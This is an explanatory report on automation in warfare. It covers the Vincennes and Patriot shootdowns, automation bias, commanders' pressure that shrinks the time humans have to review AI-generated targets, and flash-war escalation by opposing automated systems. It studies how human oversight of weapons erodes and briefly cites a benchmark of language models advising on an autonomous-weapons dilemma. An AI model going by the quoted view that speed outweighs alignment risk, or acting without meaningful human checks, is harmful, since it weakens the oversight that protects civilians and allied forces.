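Rogers had known about the possible threat for less than four minutes and had spent most of that time on the gunboats. One of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. The task force commander had agreed that the Vincennes could fire if the aircraft kept coming, provided the ship warned it first, but the commander had no live data to check the identification. The ship's repeated warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and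 the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian distress channel.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that even without the F-14 label, Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft flying towards him from a military airfield and ignoring his warnings. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers.

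Events aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, give some support to Fogarty's view. Operators there saw a Mode III code and a climbing aircraft, and two of them took it for a regular airliner. Their captain judged it no threat, but he was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Two recent papers by Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes shootdown as a case in which people overruled a machine that was right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* says that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. The paper on the West Point cadets goes further and says that the crew rejected the system's correct identification.

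The US Department of Defense investigation supports the claim about the climb but not the claim about the identification. Aegis recorded the correct altitude, speed and IFF code, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Its operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one on the radar, and Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People chose both labels, first "unknown-assumed enemy" and then "F-14". The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes flew along civilian routes.

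So the crew had no correct identification to reject. They did have the correct altitude, but they didn't use it when it mattered most. That is under-reliance on a machine, but it differs from the algorithm aversion that experimenters measure, because there is no sign that anyone looked at the altitude and decided the computer was wrong. The air-warfare officer believed his colleagues, and told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them". The crew also relied too much on one piece of equipment, since a single brief Mode II reading convinced them they were facing a fighter.

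### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, it tracks and ranks threats, but an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

The logic behind Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, heard this from one of the contractor's engineers. Almost anything Safeguard detected at that altitude during a nuclear war would have been a target. Patriot watches lower airspace, which also contains airliners and friendly aircraft. Early studies found its software too "brittle" for this, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly, and the Army at first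 told crews not to use automatic mode.

That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast for people to manage step by step. Hawley says the Army came home overconfident. He warned in 1992 against relying on automatic mode and "got nowhere". Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

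This way of working did not suit the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine and probably destroyed them all. It also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one mistake for every 20,000 flights, but two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

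Patriot was assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles in this war, not aircraft. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The two aircraft became targets only because the system classified them as missiles.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query but got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, they had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed them to do on their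 own authority, and killed both airmen.

The Patriot computer misclassified a descending Tornado with no IFF reply as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were too broad. They were based on the characteristics of many anti-radiation missiles around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

IFF failed on both sides. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that triggered no cockpit warning. The board concluded that an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would probably have made no difference if the Tornado's whole IFF unit had lost power.

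The crew were also largely cut off. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board uses "autonomously" to describe this isolation, not a machine acting alone. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

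The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats, with little on Iraq's weapons or on how to spot a false alarm. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among the causes.

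Whether this was automation bias depends on what evidence the crew had. Jovchevski and colleagues treat both Patriot shootdowns as examples and say that operators followed the system even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong. Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's mentions this. According to the British summary, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence against the classification, since their only independent check, the IFF query, seemed to confirm it. Their decision may not count as automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' own definition, which requires accessible contrary evidence. The bias is easier to find in the Army's procedures, under which crews were taught to trust software in conditions it handled badly.

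### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a person to take a second look before the system fired, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

In April, under this new arrangement, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later blamed electromagnetic interference between radars. Hawley says that the tactical director at battalion headquarters, who oversaw several batteries, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile destroyed a Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

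The extra human step was meant to prevent a mistaken launch, but the director did not realise that his order would cause one. Hawley does not say how long he had to decide, though Kahn and colleagues quote Army guidance that the time for decisions about ballistic missiles was "very limited". An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch, when Patriot operators can still abort a missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

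In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board says the aircraft attacked because the battery seemed to be an enemy missile site. The false classification led a coalition aircraft to attack its own side's battery before Patriot had launched anything.

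### What the Army changed

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He had the Army Research Laboratory study how crews worked with Patriot, and Hawley led the effort to improve their vigilance. Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to supervise it, and had not seen that supervising an automated weapon is a different job from operating one by hand.

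The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended better links between air-defence systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to Mode 4 IFF, which had already performed badly in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Britain began work on a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check after each take-off.

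The Army adopted the standby rule within days but was slower to change how it thought about automation. In 2017, Hawley wrote that the Army still did not fully understand why a level of automation designed for nuclear war at the edge of space was wrong for Patriot.

### Similar machines, different habits

Patriot and Aegis give their crews much the same choice between manual and automatic operation. Kahn and colleagues compare them to show how much depends on the organisation using them. The Army made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training consisted of rote drills that left little room for judgment. The Navy preferred to leave decisions to people. It had several qualified sailors work on identifying each aircraft, and it warned them in a 1991 training manual that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

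The Navy's approach did not save Flight 655. The Vincennes had far more people between the radar and the firing key than a Patriot control station did, but they relied on one another instead of checking the data. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check. Crist thought this removed a safeguard. The officer beside Rogers also had to handle radio reports on both the gunboats and the aircraft, so he had less time to examine the track himself.

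Telling crews to be more sceptical of machines might have helped in the Patriot cases. On the Vincennes it could have made things worse, because the crew was wrong about the altitude that the display showed correctly. In each case a person took the step that led to the launch: Rogers turned a key, the crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, and the tactical director made the launchers ready. This did not prevent any of the three shootdowns, because none of these people had both the right information and a reason to look at it.

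Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to decisions that officials and contractors made years earlier, when they developed the software with too little input from the people who would use it. Ding thinks other researchers look for causes too late, after the software is in service, whether they argue that accidents are inevitable in systems this complex or that a strong safety culture can prevent them. One of his examples is a Patriot battery that failed to stop a Scud in 1991 because a timing error grew the longer its computer ran. The missile killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

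The Vincennes shootdown and the later Patriot accidents fit Ding's argument fairly well. Fogarty praised Aegis for working as designed, but the design left altitude off the large screens and let an IFF device query an airfield while its operator thought he was querying an aircraft. Fogarty recommended changing both. Better displays would not have fixed everything, because Rogers had judged the aircraft a threat based on much more than its altitude, and a clearer Patriot screen would still have shown an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile if the classification criteria were wrong.

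Both services also taught crews to treat a missing IFF reply as a sign of danger. The Navy's 1991 manual told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF response. Patriot's software counted the lack of a reply towards its classification of the Tornado as a missile. But nearly everything in the air over Kuwait in 2003 was friendly, so a silent aircraft was much more likely to have a broken transponder than to be an enemy.

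More time would have given both crews better evidence, but waiting was risky. Rogers had already let the aircraft come from 20 miles to 10, and he believed an F-14 at that distance could soon attack his ship. At the speed Aegis recorded, Flight 655 would have reached the Vincennes about a minute and a half after he fired.

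## How does the race for speed shrink human judgment?

Captain Rogers was short of time because he thought an aircraft was about to attack the Vincennes, and he could not slow it down. Staff who check AI-generated targets for an air campaign are often short of time because their own commanders want more strikes per day. Those commanders can choose a slower pace, but they find that hard when they expect the enemy to be faster.

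### Why armed forces want to act faster

Sometimes a ship's crew must act fast to survive, because a missile or a swarm of drones may arrive seconds after the ship detects it. Speed also matters when a target can escape. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive off, so a strike on where it was an hour ago may hit an empty road.

Armed forces also collect far more information than people can examine. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

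Jamming gives commanders another reason to rely on software. The advocacy group ARI points out that a drone that depends on its operator may be useless once it loses contact. ARI considers this the strongest case for taking people out of the immediate loop, but it also considers missions without contact especially dangerous, because nobody can call the drone back if it picks the wrong target.

Robert Work, who backed Project Maven as US deputy defense secretary in 2017, has said that algorithms will push fighting to "machine speed", according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). The same paper argues that quicker reactions by individual systems could together speed up a whole force, giving it the advantage that Boyd saw in a faster decision cycle.

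### Why both sides speed up

A simple game shows how two rivals can end up moving faster than either wants. Each side either keeps its human checks or cuts them to save time. Suppose the faster side gains 3 points and the slower side loses 3. A side that cuts its checks loses 1 point through wasted weapons and mistaken attacks. It also raises the risk of unintended escalation, which takes 1 point from each side.

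| | B keeps its checks | B cuts its checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its checks | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 1 |
| A cuts its checks | A: 1, B: −4 | A: −3, B: −3 |

A and B face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by cutting its checks whether B keeps its own (1 instead of 0) or cuts them (−3 instead of −4). B faces the same choice, so both cut their checks and score −3, though both would have scored 0 by keeping them.

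*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests how language models handle such games, including a prisoner's dilemma about autonomous weapons. A defence minister asks whether to accept strict limits on the weapons or build them while a rival holds back. In the published example, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the limits. The advice a staff gets from a language model on this question may therefore depend on which company supplied the model.

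Whether a side benefits from cutting checks depends on the advantage of being faster (*a*), the harm from its own errors (*e*), and the escalation risk that each hasty side creates (*r*). Against a careful enemy, its payoff is *a* − *e* − *r* if it cuts checks and 0 if it keeps them. Against a hasty enemy, its payoff is −*e* − 2*r* if it cuts them and −*a* − *r* if it keeps them. In both cases, cutting checks is better only if *a* is greater than *e* + *r*.

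Cutting checks can fail that test if it leads to useless strikes. Suppose the enemy puts out decoys, and hurried attacks hit so many of them that the advantage of speed falls from 3 points to 1. Against a careful enemy, cutting checks now gives −1, while keeping them gives 0. Against a hasty enemy, cutting them gives −3, while keeping them gives −2. Keeping the checks is therefore better even if the enemy has dropped its own. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew the attackers' strikes. The attacking force reportedly lost about half its strength.

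The game also changes if acting first gains little but acting second could be disastrous. Suppose the faster side gains 1 point and the slower side still loses 3. Each side then does best by copying the other, so both may keep their checks or both may cut them. In this game, called a stag hunt, fear of the other side is enough to start a race. Good evidence that the enemy was keeping its checks would prevent one, but such evidence is hard to get because satellites can't show how many minutes an analyst spends on each target, as they can show the number of missile launchers.

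Real commanders don't add up points, and they may overlook some harms. An officer who lets a launcher escape will probably be criticized for it that day. The risk of a wider war falls on the whole country and is much harder to see from a targeting cell. If officers ignore *r*, they will cut checks whenever *a* is greater than *e*, even when waiting would be better for their own country.

### Forced speed and chosen speed

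The time limit on a decision sometimes comes from the weapon or the enemy, and sometimes from the commander. The person at the screen often finds it hard to tell which.

| Target | What sets the time limit | What waiting is likely to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | Its speed and distance | Possibly the ship |
| Mobile missile launcher | When its crew moves it | The chance to hit it, and perhaps the lives it takes later |
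| Headquarters building on the first night of a war | Mostly the attacker's plan | Some surprise |
| Warehouse in the third week | The attacker's schedule | Often very little |

Talbert accepts that people may have to relax some safeguards when defending against missiles and drone swarms, but wants commanders to take more time over deliberate strikes, where a mistake could do the most political and legal damage. ARI similarly wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, except in time-critical defence.

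Talbert's article opens with a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when the software highlights a building. The fuel limit is real, but whoever sent the aircraft before anyone had chosen a target helped create the emergency. If the building will still be there tomorrow, the commander can send the aircraft home.

The choice to move fast is easiest to see in attacks on fixed sites. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war, according to Al-Monitor (2026), including a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex. There can be good reasons to hit fixed sites quickly, since air-defence radars threaten pilots, and people and equipment may leave a headquarters once the first bombs fall. But these are reasons to attack many sites at once, and staff can check most of those sites in the weeks before. They can only confirm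 shortly before the strike that nothing has changed since, so a rushed schedule is most likely to cut short that final check.

The pace a commander chooses is forced on everyone below. A general who orders 1,000 strikes in a day could have ordered 500, but an analyst with a queue of targets can't make that choice. To the analyst, a deadline set by the general may seem little different from one set by an incoming missile.

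### How long is there to check a target?

One reviewer who handled 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten teams dividing the same targets would have about 14 minutes for each. Al-Monitor reports a CSIS finding that, after three weeks, the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target.

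| Pace | Time per target, one reviewer | Time per target, ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| 300 a day | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 48 minutes |
| 500 a day | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds |

These figures are averages under simple assumptions, not measurements of how long American staff spent on each target in Iran. They assume that reviewers work around the clock and that every target they review is struck. If reviewers rejected half the targets, they would have half as long for each. But reviewers may have checked many of the first day's targets before the war began, which would leave more time for the rest.

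To review 1,000 targets in a day, with one team spending an hour on each, a headquarters would need about 42 teams on duty at all times. To review 1,000 targets every hour at the same level of attention, it would need 1,000 teams. A commander who raises the number of strikes without adding reviewers reduces the time available to check each one.

In fourteen minutes, a person can probably look at a recent image and compare the address with a list of protected sites, but may not have time to send a drone for a new look or find whoever first labelled the building. In 36 seconds, even checking the image and the list would be difficult. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this might end, with the human in the loop reduced to clicking "accept, accept, accept". In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions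 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known claim about Maven comes from Probasco, who reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, while the older cell had more than 2,000 staff.

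The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. No enemy was jamming its radios or hiding among civilians. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the programme and watched one exercise, but the comparison has no footnote or accompanying definition of "performance". Some of the vagueness may be unavoidable, because Probasco thinks the details of a system still in use shouldn't be published.

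The two numbers may also count different people. The 20 worked in the targeting cell, while Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 as support staff, which suggests a much wider group. Maven needs support too, and at least 21 companies helped build the version used in the exercises. If the 2,000 includes people who gathered and prepared information, and the 20 leaves out those who supply and maintain the software, the real reduction in staff is smaller than it looks.

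Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, say that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but in Probasco's study the hundredfold cut is in staff. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* quotes Chad Wahlquist, an architect at Palantir, who said he "saw stats" in which 20 people replaced 2,000 intelligence officers. His account is second-hand and comes from the company that sells the software, so it doesn't confirm Probasco's figure.

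Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, gave a more modest estimate. He said on a podcast that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that cites The Economist. He added that Maven had improved since. Planning a whole operation is a bigger job than running a targeting cell, so both figures could be right. Tenfold is the safer figure for a whole headquarters.

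CSIS also says the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran were ten times what was possible before Maven. It cites an anonymous official who credits image-recognition software with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Kahn and colleagues say that information reached senior American commanders in Iran within minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. These figures all measure output or speed, not how many targets were wrong or how many mistakes people caught.

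If 20 people handled 1,000 targets in a day, working 12-hour shifts with ten on duty at a time, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's attention. With 2,000 people on the same shifts, each target would get 24 hours of work. Much of that older work was probably drudgery not worth bringing back, but it also gave many people a chance to notice that something was wrong.

### Can faster software give people more time to think?

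Maven's supporters argue that it improves judgment by taking over drudgery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated in a March 2026 interview that before such software, analysts spent about 3% of their time on analysis and the rest gathering data. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

Suppose, based on Cukor's figures, that a team spends 97 minutes gathering data on each target and three minutes analysing it. New software then cuts the gathering to seven minutes. The team could now spend 93 minutes analysing each target, or it could keep the analysis at three minutes and process ten targets in the same 100 minutes. The second option increases output tenfold but gives nobody more time to think about each target.

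The reported tenfold rise in strikes fits the second outcome better, though partly because of the numbers chosen here. Even then, analysts might use the three minutes better than before, because they can compare sources more easily on one map than by carrying printouts between terminals. Cukor's percentages are also a rough guess by someone with a stake in the programme.

Probasco describes one case in which people clearly used their judgment. Soldiers in the Maven programme noticed that an algorithm was working less well as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. They had regular contact with the developers and a 90-day cycle of exercises and updates. An analyst in the middle of an air campaign might notice the same problem but have no chance to act on it before the next target.

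In the experiments described earlier, Skitka's students used contrary evidence well when they had time, but the ranking in Cummings and Guerlain's missile task made students faster without making them significantly more accurate. People don't automatically use the time they save to check their decisions. A fairer test of Maven would give two groups the same software and the same targets, hold one group to the old pace, and count the errors each group missed.

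### Options the commander never sees

Even unlimited time to check the targets on a screen doesn't help a commander judge those the software left out. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls this the "triage trap". It can affect even a commander with no automation bias, because the software has already removed the alternatives and the commander can only approve or refuse what is left.

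Suppose software ranks 200 buildings by how likely they are to be an enemy headquarters and displays the top ten. The real headquarters ranks fourteenth because its occupants send messages by courier and make few radio calls. An analyst could correctly reject all ten buildings and still not find it. Telling the analyst to be more sceptical would prevent a strike on the wrong building, but it wouldn't reveal the headquarters. We can learn little about this problem from the experiments on automation bias, because participants usually knew what the possible answers were.

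Talbert saw something similar in a training exercise in which software monitored a hotel's security cameras for a person playing an opposing agent. The agent left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise, and the software ranked that camera's images below more confident matches elsewhere. When another sensor later suggested that the agent had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the agent's slightly uneven walk. The team recovered because it had a second source of information and time to review the footage.

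The option a system leaves out could also be the one least likely to widen a war. A system built to find targets may never suggest waiting a day, or striking a similar site farther from a neighbour's border. Talbert warns that AI recommendations can lead to strikes that a commander might otherwise have skipped. Such a strike could cause inadvertent escalation even if the target is genuine, the attack is lawful and nobody believes anything false.

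Staff officers have always discarded most of the options before briefing a commander. But the commander can ask a staff officer what she left out and why, and she may remember a doubtful case that bothered her. Software could be better at this, since it can store all 200 buildings and the reason for each ranking. Whether anyone looks at number 14 depends on how the display is designed and whether the commander allows time for it. Talbert agrees that the problem lies more in institutions than in software. The evidence so far is a few examples, which show that the triage trap can happen but not how often it does.

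### What the United States, China and Russia are aiming for

American policy now treats speed as a goal in itself. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In the strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and argues that AI will make American forces more lethal and efficient. He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not do what its users intend.

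Hegseth ordered seven leading projects to report monthly on how quickly they deploy AI and how long their operational cycles take. One of them, Agent Network, is developing AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. A new board can waive rules not set by law, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". The War Department's announcement of the strategy also said that Under Secretary Emil Michael wants to match the pace of private AI companies to keep "decision superiority" in battle.

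Much of this concerns how fast the Pentagon adopts software, not how fast people decide to fire, but rapid adoption can also weaken judgment. Hegseth wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Operators need experience with a model to know when to trust it, and someone who has spent months learning where one model fails may have to start again with the next. The strategy also calls for measures of AI's effect on missions, which could include mistaken strikes, but it does not specifically require anyone to measure how often people catch the software's errors. A project manager who wants a good monthly report therefore has a clearer incentive to save time than to check for errors.

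On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drones and robots into all the services. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that can adapt, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) quotes him saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The Pentagon also wants cheaper weapons because it doubts it can keep relying on some of the world's most expensive ones.

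The command does not fully exist yet. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing its commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is seeking legislation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if none passes. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass.

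The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. Such numbers could reduce human judgment even though the published wording does not call for that. An operator who supervises 50 drones has little more than a minute an hour for each, so the drones will have to make more decisions themselves unless the command also trains many more operators.

China and Russia appear to want similar gains. Kahn and colleagues say that both, like the United States, are experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* reported in 2019 that some Chinese scholars had gone further and predicted a "battlefield singularity", in which fighting moves faster than people can make decisions. Their prediction does not establish that China's government wants to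 remove people from decisions. The Gobi exercises suggest that Chinese forces are also preparing to exploit an enemy that relies too heavily on fast targeting.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that competition between states over AI would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Secrecy probably adds to the pressure. American planners can't observe how long a Chinese or Russian officer takes to approve a strike, and a planner who fears being second has good reason to assume the approval is quick.

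## Could opposing automated systems escalate a fight before anyone can stop them?

Opposing automated systems could probably escalate a fight faster than people could stop it, but only under conditions that seldom occur together. Both sides would need systems that respond to force with force without waiting for orders, each response would have to be stronger than the last, and the weapons would have to reach their targets within seconds. This scenario is called a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by almost a tenth within minutes. The main works on the subject describe no real flash war and rely instead on reasoning about how such systems would interact and on accidents in civilian markets.

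### The arguments for a flash war

One argument comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents and held that they are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Nobody can foresee every way the parts of a complex system will interact, and tight coupling means that each failure sets off the next before anyone can react. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several automatic safety devices switched on within 13 seconds of the first fault. The operators took eight minutes to find one valve that was wrongly closed and more than two hours to find another that was stuck open.

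In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, applied Perrow's theory to weapons that choose their own targets. He thinks war is more dangerous than a power station in this respect because an enemy is trying to make the system fail. Rivals also keep their algorithms secret, so neither side can test how its weapons will behave when they meet the other's.

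Scharre cites estimates that even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors in every 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a program of 20 million lines, about the size of the F-35 fighter's, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Every copy of a weapon would share the same errors, so thousands of identical drones could make the same mistake at the same moment, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do.

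Scharre's argument depends on weapons attacking without a person approving each shot. When a person must approve every shot, he expects mistakes but not runaway ones. He points out that Patriot crews failed to prevent the 2003 shootdowns but were able to stop the system before it attacked more friendly aircraft. He also covers the subject in his book *Army of None*. In Foreign Policy (2018), he warned that battlefields lack the automatic halts that regulators use to contain market crashes.

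In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones close together during a crisis. Each swarm's software must react to signs of an attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, or a sudden turn by the other swarm, could then start the shooting. Altmann and Sauer accept that this escalation would not occur if only one side had such weapons.

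Michael Horowitz, who ran the nine-country survey on automation bias with Lauren Kahn, also wrote *When Speed Kills* (2019). According to Oxford Talks' summary of a lecture with the same title, the paper examines how autonomous weapons could affect arms races, crises and wartime escalation. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz as saying that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner but can also make it lose sooner. A government that expects to lose within hours has a reason to attack first, or to decide before a crisis begins that its weapons may fire without approval.

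Scharre's argument, like Altmann and Sauer's, depends on weapons that fire without approval, while Horowitz's depends only on leaders who fear a quick defeat. Keeping a person in charge of every launch would therefore block a spiral between swarms but would do less to stop a frightened government from ordering the first strike itself. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history along these lines, in which Chinese and American leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange after a flash war although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The story illustrates the officers' fears but is not evidence of how likely such a war is.

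### What happened on 6 May 2010

The flash crash involved E-mini contracts, which investors use to bet on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or to protect themselves against a fall in it. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the account that American market regulators published that September. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when prices were already swinging, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

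High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began passing them among themselves. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to regulators' findings reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This made the market look busy even though few people wanted to hold the contracts. Because the fund's program sold in proportion to trading volume, this trading allowed it to sell faster.

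By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. According to *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), the exchange chairman's evidence to the US Senate, the price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second. That left it almost 8% below its high for the hour.

The exchange's software calculated that the next automatic sales would push the price down too far, and stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. FOW reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. The pause gave buyers time to come in, though it didn't fix or switch off any trader's algorithm.

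Duffy had an interest in crediting his own exchange's safeguard. The regulators describe the same order of events, but neither account proves that the price would have kept falling without the pause.

Individual shares kept falling because the five-second pause applied only to the contracts on Duffy's exchange. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several companies, but Duffy thinks orders then moved to other exchanges without the same protection. More than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent. The fall was too small to trigger a halt across the whole market.

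The causes of the 2010 flash crash are still disputed. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* calls high-frequency trading algorithms the main drivers. Kirilenko and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because they compared each trader's activity on 6 May with the previous three days and found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. These firms and the slower market makers together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Scharre notes that American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and he concludes only that automated trading made the crash worse.

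If Kirilenko and colleagues are right, the high-frequency programs behaved as usual under a load too large for them to absorb. A military system could likewise pass every exercise and then, without malfunctioning, help cause a disaster the first time it faced an unfamiliar opponent during a period of tension.

### Knight Capital's runaway program

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its own software. The SEC, the American markets regulator, reported in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a technician had installed new code on only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had once counted completed purchases so that it would stop when a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 programmers moved the counter without testing the effect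 on the old code.

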